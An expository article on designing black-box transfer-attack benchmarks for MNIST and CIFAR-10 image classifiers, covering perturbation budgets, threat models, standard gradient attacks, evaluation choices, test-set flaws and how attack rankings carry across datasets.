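# Designing benchmarks for black-box transfer attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10: target models, accuracy thresholds and test-set sizes

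## What does a transfer-attack benchmark measure?

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public collections of labelled images that have long been used to test such networks. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

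An adversarial example is an image changed, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, even if it has a different design or was trained on different data. A transfer attack relies on this. The attacker prepares images on a network they own, the surrogate model, and uses them against a network they have never seen, the target model.

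A transfer-attack benchmark measures how often target models misclassify altered images. That rate depends on which targets the evaluator builds or chooses, which images count, how much the attacker may change them, and what the attacker may know.

### How far the attacker may change an image

Put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Mathematicians call the largest single change the l-infinity norm of the difference between two images, so papers speak of an "l-infinity limit". Within it the attacker may move every pixel at once, each by up to ε in either direction. For a classifier f with loss L, an image x and its correct label y, the attacker looks for

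$$\max_{x'}\; L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^d,$$

where d is the number of pixel values and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The loss stands in for what the attacker really wants, a wrong label, because a computer can follow the slope of a loss and cannot follow the slope of a yes-or-no outcome. The substitution is imperfect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, though they called every altered image "adversarial" all the same. An attack produces candidates, and the benchmark counts how many of them work.

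*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can matter. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even if the limit on each pixel stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03125, the shift is 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.02.

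The usual perturbation budget is about ten times larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 0.3 on MNIST and 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. They also noted that a budget above 0.5 makes the test pointless, because the attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey square.

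Real attackers do not have to obey an l-infinity limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls this kind of limit "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defends it because it is exact enough to compute with and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules too. But a target that survives a benchmark attack may still misclassify an image that has been rotated or contains a sticker.

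### What the attacker may know

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model, the assumptions an evaluation makes about the attacker, into goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most transfer benchmarks the goal is to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack), while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. The perturbation budget sets the attacker's capability. The main families of attack differ in what they assume the attacker knows.

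A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel. A query-based attacker lacks the weights but can send images to the target and adjust them based on its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides query-based attacks into score-based attacks, which use the target's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label. A transfer attacker creates the image using only the surrogate and gets no outputs from the target before submitting it. Hybrid attacks, which start from a surrogate and then refine the image with queries, fall outside a pure transfer benchmark.

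Transfer attacks differ in what the attacker has to work with. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that work without the target's weights and sorted them by whether the attacker may query the target, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. Two papers can both use the term "transfer attack" but make completely different assumptions about the attacker's data.

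A crude attack method can do better by transfer than with full access to the target, so a transfer score is not necessarily a lower bound on what the same method would achieve with full access. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports an example from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, using a network that had trained on adversarial examples. A one-step attack using the network's own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack computed on an undefended network and transferred gave 36.3%. Training had made the network's gradients a poor guide to its weaknesses.

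### The NoBox setting

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, gave the strict version of the transfer setting a name, NoBox (for "non-interactive blackbox"), and a definition with five parts:

- The target model, f_t. The attacker has no access to it at any time and may not send it a single query.
- The target examples, D: the labelled images the attacker tries to corrupt. The attacker has these by necessity.
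- A hypothesis class, F: a set of models that the attacker knows to include the target. It can be as narrow as the target alone or as wide as every network of a general design such as DenseNet.
- A reference dataset, D_ref, similar to the target's training data, for example a fresh sample from the same source. It narrows the class, because the attacker can assume that the target classifies such data well.
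- A representative classifier, f_c: a member of F that the attacker can train and take gradients from. This is the surrogate.

A NoBox attacker knows only that the target model belongs to a class F. A good attack therefore has to work across the class, and a benchmark with a single target network tests the attack on only one member.

The definition is also loose in places. "Similar" data could mean the same training set or a separate sample, and Bose and colleagues ran experiments of both kinds under "NoBox" headings. In one, the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training images, and in another, the attacker knew the training images but not the architecture.

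### The attacks that results name

Nearly all the standard attacks belong to one family, in which each later attack fixes a flaw in an earlier one. In the formulas below, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the surrogate's loss at image x, with the correct label held fixed, and sign(·) replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1, leaving zeros unchanged.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size in the direction that raises the loss at every pixel:

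$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x)).$$

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result back inside the budget:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\},\qquad x_0=x.$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget and can restart several times.

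Momentum (MI-FGSM, or MI) comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total g of past gradients, each scaled to a common size, and follows the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

The decay factor μ sets how long old gradients keep their influence. Input diversity (DI), from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, computes the gradient on a distorted copy of the image. With probability p it resizes the image at random and pads the edges with zeros; otherwise it leaves the image alone. Writing T for that random operation,

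$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(T(x_t;p)))\}.$$

Using T in the momentum formula combines the two ideas. If p is 0, only momentum remains. If μ is also 0, the attack is I-FGSM, and if it then takes just a single step of size ε, it is FGSM.

Momentum and input diversity address overfitting, in which many small greedy steps find a weakness in the surrogate that other networks may not share. Dong and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a related network, Inception-v4, as the target. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images against the surrogate and 28.2% against the target. I-FGSM succeeded on 100% against the surrogate but only 22.8% against the target. Adding momentum kept the surrogate rate at 100% and raised the target rate to 48.8%.

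Labels for these attacks are less uniform than the formulas suggest. The "DI-Attack" in the tables of Bose and colleagues already contains momentum. Their "TID-Attack" adds to that a smoothing of the gradient meant to make the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image, and "SGM-Attack", the skip gradient method, applies only to architectures with skip connections, links that let a signal bypass some layers. Their own attack, AEG, works differently from all of these. It trains a second network, a generator g, to produce the altered images while the representative classifier trains to resist them:

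$$\max_{g}\min_{f_c\in F}\;\mathbb{E}\,[L(f_c(g(x,y,z)),y)],$$

where z is a random input and the generator must respect the budget. Once trained, the generator needs no gradients to attack a new image.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The CIFAR-10 experiment in which Bose and colleagues attacked unfamiliar architectures shows the usual order of work.

The evaluator first trains the target models, choosing which architectures to include, what data and training method to use, and how many copies of each to make. Bose and colleagues trained ten copies of each of five architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18, Wide ResNet, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) so that the results for an architecture would not depend on a single training run.

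The evaluator next checks the targets' accuracy on unaltered images. The five groups of targets had average error rates between 6.8% and 13.1%. For comparison, the four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Jiang and Chen (2026) trained in *The Scissors Effect* had error rates between 4.6% and 6.2%. The evaluator must choose the minimum accuracy for a target and decide what to do with networks that fall short.

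In this experiment, each attack used a single surrogate network, such as a ResNet-18, trained on the same data as the targets. An evaluator could instead train the surrogate on separate data, exclude its architecture from the target group, or let the attacker combine several surrogates.

The choice of test images affects what a benchmark measures. Xie and colleagues reasoned that attacking an image the network already gets wrong means little, so they kept 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in their test classified correctly. Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported accuracy on the unaltered ones as a baseline. Filtering makes the test set depend on which networks were used to select it. The more networks that must classify an image correctly, the easier the remaining images are likely to be.

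The attacker's code then runs on the surrogate and crafts one altered image for each original. The evaluator fixes the budget, the step size and the number of steps. Bose and colleagues allowed every iterative attack 100 steps, often five to ten times what the attacks' inventors had used, because they found that most of the attacks improved with more steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Jiang and Chen used ten steps. Suya and colleagues object to equal step counts, arguing that a real attacker cares about elapsed time and that an attack with faster steps could fit in more of them. Whichever rule applies, the attacker has to settle the number of steps without looking at the targets, or the test is no longer NoBox.

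The evaluator then runs every target on the finished images and records the labels. On CIFAR-10, the same few published robust networks are natural choices for both surrogate and target, and using one network in both roles turns a transfer result into a white-box one. The scripts that Jiang and Chen released stop when they detect such an overlap. The evaluator must also decide whether to compute the success rate over all images, only those the target classified correctly before the attack, or only those that both the surrogate and the target did. Jiang and Chen found that these success rates differ by whole percentage points.

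Last, the evaluator averages the results over the target models. Wang and colleagues crafted adversarial ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 and averaged over thirteen models and defences, including the ResNet-50 itself. Momentum averaged 38.3% and FGSM 30.3%. Without the ResNet-50, the averages are about 33.1% and 28.7%, and momentum's lead shrinks from 8.0 points to about 4.5. The theory behind AEG concerns the hardest target in the class, which an average does not measure, because an attack can do well on average and still fail completely against one architecture.

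### Why the score does not belong to the attack alone

In symbols, the quantity that the whole procedure estimates is

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{f_s}\,\mathbb{E}_{f_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_t(A(x,y;f_s))\neq y\}\big].$$

Here A is the attack with all its settings, f_s is a surrogate, f_t is a target, and the bracket equals 1 when the target misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise. The three averages are over the populations of surrogates, targets and images that the evaluator has in mind. An actual benchmark uses a sample of trained networks and test images from those populations, so its score also has sampling error. Changing any of the populations changes R(A), even if the attack stays the same.

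Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD against a single robust CIFAR-10 network, using gradients from three different networks. The target's error was 12.7% on unaltered images. It rose to 50.0% when the attack used the target's own gradients and to 35.8% when it used those of an independently trained copy of the robust network. With gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images, the error was 14.0%, only slightly above the error on unaltered images. An evaluator who saw only the last figure might conclude that seven-step PGD hardly works.

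Transfer success also depends on which network is the surrogate and which is the target. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and on one trained to resist them, then tested each set on the other network. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the images made on the ordinary one, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the resistant one. With the surrogate fixed, the choice of target can matter more than the choice between two attacks. In the ImageNet results of Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack with a ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded on 57.9% of images against a VGG-16 and 14.5% against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Plain FGSM from the same surrogate succeeded on 54.6% against the VGG-16.

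The choice of surrogate can change how attacks rank, as Jiang and Chen's experiments with input diversity show. On ImageNet, applying random resizing at every step raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points with an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, but lowered it by 9.9 points with a robust surrogate. On CIFAR-10, resizing lowered the rate by 8.4 and 7.1 points with two robust surrogates. With an ordinary ResNet-18, it raised the rate by 3.9 points when applied 40% of the time and by only 0.5 when always applied. Any claim that input diversity improves transfer therefore needs to name the surrogate. An evaluator who attacks from a robust surrogate and leaves input diversity on by habit will overestimate the target's resistance.

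## Why are MNIST and CIFAR-10 used, and what can they show?

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Each digit is centered, and nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Even a small neural network can classify more than 99% of the test images correctly.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The images are a sample of Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered automatically from image search engines and shrunk to 32×32 pixels (Barz and Denzler, 2019, *Do We Train on Test Data?*). Barz and Denzler trained six well-known architectures on CIFAR-10 and got error rates between 3.6% and 5.9%.

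Ordinary networks make many more mistakes on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, than on MNIST or CIFAR-10. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, lists a ResNet-50 with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and another with 76.2% on ImageNet. On the small datasets, a strong attack therefore causes most of the errors that an evaluator counts afterward.

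### What the usual budgets allow

The budgets that Mądry and colleagues used, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, have become customary. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, also uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*.

On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker turn black background dark grey and white strokes light grey. The change is visible, but the digit stays readable. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 ends at 0.3 or below, and one that starts at exactly 1 ends at 0.7 or above, so rounding to 0 or 1 restores the original value. Only the grey pixels along the edges of strokes can cross 0.5. A network that learns to round its inputs can therefore resist MNIST attacks, but this would not work on photographs, where most pixels have intermediate values.

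On CIFAR-10, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At normal size the change is hard to notice, although faint speckle may show in flat areas such as sky.

Some papers give the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.03125, which is 8/256 rather than 8/255. The 0.4% difference hardly matters while the images stay in memory as decimal numbers, but it can matter when the evaluator saves them as ordinary image files, which store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On that scale the limit is 7.97, so a change of 8 exceeds it. If the limit is strictly enforced, the attacker can change each value by at most 7, an eighth less than intended.

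The budget on MNIST is about ten times the one on CIFAR-10, but it does not make attacks ten times as strong. In the linear example from Goodfellow and colleagues, with weights of size 0.01, a budget of 0.3 over MNIST's 784 pixels could shift the sum by up to 0.3 × 0.01 × 784 = 2.35. However, most MNIST pixels are already black or white, so they can change in only one direction. If positive and negative weights are equally common, this rules out about half of the changes the attacker wants and reduces the shift to about 1.2, compared with 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The weights in real networks are not all the same size, so no fixed ratio converts one budget into the other.

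Success rates also rise steeply with the budget. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024), which studies how altering the image during an attack affects transfer, tested several attacks on CIFAR-10 at two budgets. With a VGG surrogate, one attack succeeded on 54.3% of images at ε = 0.02 and on 85.2% at ε = 0.04. Because doubling the budget can add 31 points on the same images and targets, an evaluator cannot conclude anything by comparing an attack's score of 90% on MNIST with its score of 60% on CIFAR-10. Averaging the two scores makes no sense either, since attacks are comparable only within one dataset and at one budget.

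### Why small datasets suit a designed benchmark

The main advantage of MNIST and CIFAR-10 is that evaluators can train the target models themselves. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, which networks usually process at 224×224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values each. One pass through that set involves about 1,250 times as many pixel values as one pass through CIFAR-10's. Training fifty targets from scratch, as Bose and colleagues did for their experiment on unfamiliar architectures, is feasible on CIFAR-10 but would require a very large amount of computation on ImageNet.

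Evaluators who work on ImageNet usually download published networks instead of training their own. Two downloaded networks may differ in architecture, training schedule, data augmentation and random seed at once, so if an attack works on one and fails on the other, the evaluator cannot tell why. An evaluator who trains the targets can change one thing at a time. Training ten copies that differ only in their seeds shows how much of a result is due to the seed. Training the surrogate on one half of the data and the targets on the other half shows whether the attack depends on shared training images.

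Attacking every test image also takes little compute when the dataset is small. Zheng and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 ImageNet images, and the larger number reduces sampling error.

MNIST takes even less compute, which makes it useful for checking code and trying out a design before running the full version. It is a poor guide to which attack is best, because some attack components do nothing on it. For example, Yun and colleagues found that computing part of the gradient on a greyscale copy of the image was one of the more effective additions, but MNIST images are already grey.

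### What ten classes and tiny images leave out

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so nearly every wrong answer is a serious mistake, such as calling a ship a frog. Even the most similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, are different things. ImageNet has many classes that are almost the same. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack that, on a small budget, changed a network's answer from "dam" to "groyne", a low barrier built out into the water. An untargeted benchmark counts that as a full success. The datasets differ even more for targeted attacks, because the attacker has nine wrong labels to choose from on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

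Image size also affects attack success. Zheng and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to several sizes and attacked each version. Because shrinking itself causes errors, they measured transfer attacks by how much they added to the error rate. Every attack added less on smaller images. Their geometric explanation is that an attacker who controls fewer pixels has fewer directions to search for a nearby wrong answer, and usually has to change the image more to reach one. The linear argument leads to the same conclusion. An evaluator who applies the same budget to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 should therefore expect lower success rates on CIFAR-10, other things being equal. However, the experiment used networks built for full-size photographs, and a network trained on small images from the start may behave differently.

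CIFAR-10 also offers no natural way to test whether an attack survives image preprocessing. Real services resize, crop and often compress images, which can blur or remove a small perturbation. ImageNet networks expect different input sizes, so resizing is an issue even in the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues put their finished adversarial images through each target's own resizing step, and noted that most earlier work had skipped this. Standard CIFAR-10 networks all take 32×32 images, so an attack never has to survive resizing.

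Yun and colleagues made adversarial examples on four ImageNet networks and sent them to Google's commercial image-recognition service. Their strongest attack changed the service's answer on 82.1% of images, and the weakest of the attacks they compared changed it on 72.6%. The test was informative because they had full-size images, and it would show little with 32-pixel images like those in CIFAR-10.

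### Wrong labels and repeated images

Both test sets contain flaws, and an evaluator needs to know whether these could change which attack appears stronger. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people check the flagged labels. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. ImageNet's validation set had 2,916 wrong labels, about 6% of the total.

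Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog is labelled "cat". A target that answers "dog" counts as fooled whatever the attack did, so almost every attack gets credit for that image. If a share q of the labels is wrong, one attack's lead over another shrinks to roughly (1 − q) times its true size. Even if CIFAR-10's share of wrong labels were as high as the ten-dataset average, a 5-point lead would shrink only to about 4.8 points, and the order would stay the same. Most of the problem goes away if the benchmark counts only images where the target's answer matched the label before the attack. Similarly, Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the bad labels did not change how models ranked by ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

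The second flaw is that some CIFAR-10 test images are nearly identical to training images. Barz and Denzler trained a small network, used its internal features to find each test image's closest match, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a match in the training set and 39 with a match elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None was an exact copy, but most came from the same original photograph with a different crop, colour or scale.

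Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had earlier counted about 800 duplicates, or 8% of the test images, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They looked at each test image's ten nearest neighbours under two measures of similarity and counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose. The two counts probably differ because the teams searched differently and were not equally strict about what counted as a duplicate.

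Barz and Denzler's ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the test images that had a match in the training set, but misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set. The duplicates still have only a small effect on overall accuracy. If a network scores 93% overall and gets every one of the 8% of duplicates right, its accuracy on the rest is 92.4%, which is 0.6 points lower. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) also reports a difference of 0.6 points.

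None of these studies attacked the duplicates, but it is possible to put a limit on how much they could matter. Let d be the share of duplicates, and let Δ be one attack's lead over another in percentage points. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{all}}=(1-d)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}+d\,\Delta_{\text{dup}}.$$

Suppose attack A leads attack B by 5 points on the non-duplicate images. If 3.25% of the test images are duplicates, as Barz and Denzler found, B could not close the gap even by fooling the target on every duplicate while A failed on all of them. With the 8% estimate, B would need a lead of 57.5 points on the duplicates, which is hard to imagine, but a lead of under 6 points there would cancel a half-point lead for A. Evaluators who want to rank attacks that closely can repeat the test on ciFAIR-10, a version of the test set in which Barz and Denzler replaced every duplicate they had found. When they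 re-tested their six networks on it, error rates rose by 0.41 points on average, and the only two networks that changed places had been 0.01 points, or one image, apart.

### Recent benchmarks have moved towards ImageNet

None of the main recent benchmarks of transfer attacks uses MNIST, and several also leave out CIFAR-10. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared more than thirty attacks on ten ImageNet networks. *RobustBlack* (2024) covers 13 attacks and eight defences, all on ImageNet. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses only 1,000 images from a 2017 competition dataset whose classes match ImageNet's.

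BlackboxBench and *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) both use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *TransferBench* evaluates attacks that use several surrogates at once, but eight of its eleven targets are ImageNet networks.

Moving to ImageNet gives evaluators realistic images and a wide choice of published networks, but much less control over how those networks were trained. In practice, ImageNet evaluations have also used smaller test sets.

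### Do attacks rank the same way on both datasets?

Researchers have published little direct evidence on whether attack results carry over from one dataset to another. Zheng and colleagues ran their attacks on both datasets, but their analysis concentrates on ImageNet. To check whether their results "generalize", they drew a fresh set of 1,000 ImageNet images five times, and the attacks kept the same order. This suggests that the ranking does not depend much on which ImageNet images are used, but it does not test whether the ranking holds on a different dataset.

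An earlier version of *The Ultimate Combo* comes closer, with results for seven attacks on both datasets. Each attack alters the image in some way before computing the gradient, as input diversity does:

- DST resizes the image, shifts it and scales down its pixel values.
- VMI-DST adds a correction based on gradients at nearby points.
- Admix-DT blends in other images.
- UNDP-DT adds noise and drops patches of the perturbation.
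- GS-DST, one of the paper's own attacks, adds greyscale copies to DST.
- UltComb-Base and UltComb-Gen, also the paper's own, combine many alterations that Yun and colleagues found by automated search.

The fairest comparison uses Inception-v3 as the surrogate architecture for both datasets and includes only ordinarily trained targets, seven on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet budget of 8/255, about 0.031, falls between the two CIFAR-10 budgets. The table gives average success rates in percent.

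| Attack | ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltComb-Gen | 80.5 | 54.1 | 83.6 |
| UNDP-DT | 79.3 | 33.4 | 59.4 |
| UltComb-Base | 74.8 | 46.1 | 73.5 |
| GS-DST | 70.2 | 38.1 | 63.6 |
| VMI-DST | 66.3 | 23.3 | 47.3 |
| DST | 64.4 | 38.3 | 65.1 |
| Admix-DT | 62.5 | 38.5 | 65.6 |

The same attack is best in every column, even though Yun and colleagues searched for it using ImageNet. The other attacks rank very differently on the two datasets. UNDP-DT is a very close second on ImageNet but sixth on CIFAR-10, and nine of the 21 possible pairs among the seven attacks change order. Some of these changes mean little, because GS-DST, DST and Admix-DT are within half a point of each other on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget.

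The attack rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 agree better when results are averaged over all the surrogates. At the paper's main ImageNet budget of 16/255, the three attacks that Yun and colleagues designed take the top three places in the same order on both datasets. Only four of the 21 pairs of attacks change order: UNDP-DT and VMI-DST each beat both DST and Admix-DT on ImageNet but lose to both on CIFAR-10. The differences in those four pairs are sizable, however. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, DST averages 46.8% and VMI-DST 22.8%, although VMI-DST is the same attack with an extra step meant to improve it.

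The datasets may not explain all of this, because the networks also differ and Yun and colleagues mostly kept default attack settings, many of which other researchers had chosen for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results are also inconsistent. The paper's text gives GS-DST an average of 74.9% at ε = 0.02, but the values in its table average 48.1%. GS-DST is ahead of the four older attacks with either average, but the figures need checking before anyone relies on the exact gaps.

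The published version also tests CIFAR-10 targets trained to resist transfer. VMI-DST again came last at both budgets, so its weakness on CIFAR-10 extends beyond ordinary targets. UNDP-DT did better against these targets, beating DST by 52.6% to 46.7% at ε = 0.04, so its low place in the table is partly due to which CIFAR-10 networks it faced.

Jiang and Chen's results also suggest that how much an attack component helps depends on the dataset. With ordinary surrogates, resizing at every step helped far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

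Attack results can seem to depend on the dataset more than they do, because researchers customarily use different perturbation budgets for different datasets. Wang and colleagues used 16/255 on ImageNet, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Zheng and colleagues found that four transfer attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) did very well with a large budget but weakened more than the others with a small one. These attacks try to change what the image appears to contain, which requires larger perturbations. They could therefore look strong on ImageNet and weak on CIFAR-10 purely because of the budget.

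Broader conclusions may carry over more easily than exact rankings. In a presentation of *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues reported that existing multi-surrogate attacks did worse than simple baselines in every scenario they tried, covering both datasets. Many of these attacks also query the target, so the result is not directly about the NoBox setting. None of these benchmarks provides even this limited evidence for MNIST, and an attack's rank on MNIST is no evidence of how it would rank on photographs.

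## How much may the attacker know about the target's training data?

Evaluators who train their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets can also choose which training images the surrogate and target share. Usually they share all of them. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* assumes that the attacker knows the target's training data but not its architecture, weights or preprocessing, and most recent work makes the same assumption.

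Outside the laboratory, an attacker is more likely to know the target's model type than its training data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) points out that many companies discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. A reviewer of the paper by Bose and colleagues asked whether a training set might be "even more precious than the trained models".

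### From the same images to no shared labels

Under the most generous assumption, the attacker has the target's exact training set. This is also the easiest setup to build, because the evaluator can train every network on the standard 60,000 MNIST or 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and change only the random seed or the architecture. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used 102 copies of a VGG-19, all trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, with two as surrogates and 100 as targets. An evaluator who downloads public CIFAR-10 networks usually makes this assumption too, because nearly all of those networks were trained on the same 50,000 images.

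Under a less generous assumption, the attacker has different images from the same source. The evaluator shuffles the training set, splits it into non-overlapping parts, and trains the surrogate on one part and the targets on the others. Each part should have the same class proportions, so that class balance doesn't become a second difference between surrogate and target. The drawback is that each network trains on fewer images, which usually makes it less accurate. Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set in half, for example, leaves 25,000 images for each network.

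An attacker who knows less has a different dataset with the same labels. For MNIST, the evaluator could train the surrogate on USPS, a smaller set of digits scanned from American mail. For CIFAR-10, the evaluator could use CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and adds 210,000 downsized ImageNet images to CIFAR-10's own. The evaluator should train the surrogate only on the ImageNet images.

The least generous assumption is that the surrogate and target share no labels. An evaluator could train the surrogate on the digits 0 to 4 and the targets on 5 to 9, or attack CIFAR-10 targets using a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes. The standard attack formulas then don't work as written, because they raise the surrogate's loss on the correct label, and a surrogate trained only on the digits 0 to 4 has no output for "7".

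Suya and colleagues use a coarser scale of no, partial and complete overlap. Their "complete" category includes both an attacker who has the exact training set and one who has only a fresh sample from the same source.

### Training the surrogate and targets on separate splits

Bose and colleagues tested attacks in which the surrogate and target were trained on separate samples. They randomly divided each training set into splits of 10,000 images and trained one classifier on each. One classifier served as the surrogate and the rest as targets. They then repeated the test with a different surrogate and averaged the results to limit the effect of an unusually good or bad surrogate. If the splits do not overlap, CIFAR-10 yields five classifiers and 5 × 4 = 20 surrogate-target pairs, while MNIST yields six classifiers and 30 pairs.

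The momentum attack succeeded on 87.5% of images on MNIST and 56.8% on CIFAR-10. An appendix table gives higher success rates, 93.7% and 99.9%, for networks that were all trained on the full data. The two experiments also differ in several other ways, so the 43-point gap on CIFAR-10 can't be attributed to shared training images alone.

| | Split experiment | Full-data experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per network | 10,000 | 60,000 (MNIST) or 50,000 (CIFAR-10) |
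| Surrogate and target trained on the same images? | No | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 architecture | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
| Surrogate | Several in turn | One picked at random |
| Measure | Attack success rate | Error rate |
| Momentum attack, MNIST | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| Momentum attack, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 99.9% |

The architecture probably explains much of the CIFAR-10 gap. An earlier version of the paper gives momentum results for three architectures, where the attacker used another model with the target's architecture and all of its training data. The target's error was 66.1% for DenseNet-121, 83.6% for ResNet-18 and 99.9% for Wide ResNet. The published version gives 74.6% for ResNet-18. Comparing that figure with 56.8% is fairer, and reduces the gap from 43.1 points to 17.8.

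Even those 17.8 points are not purely an effect of sharing images, because the full-data networks also had five times as many of them. Write R_same(n) for the success rate when surrogate and target train on the same n images, and R_sep(n) for the rate when they train on separate sets of n images. Then

$$R_{\text{same}}(50{,}000)-R_{\text{sep}}(10{,}000)=\big[R_{\text{same}}(50{,}000)-R_{\text{same}}(10{,}000)\big]+\big[R_{\text{same}}(10{,}000)-R_{\text{sep}}(10{,}000)\big].$$

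The first bracket is the effect of having more data, and the second is the effect of sharing it. Bose and colleagues measured only the two quantities on the left. Measuring the missing one, R_same(10,000), would take little compute, since it requires only training a second network on each split with a new random seed and attacking it from the first.

The gap would shrink further if the success rate leaves out images that the target already got wrong, because the error rate counts them. With a clean error of, say, 15%, a success rate of 56.8% corresponds to an error rate of about 63%, assuming the attack never corrects an existing mistake.

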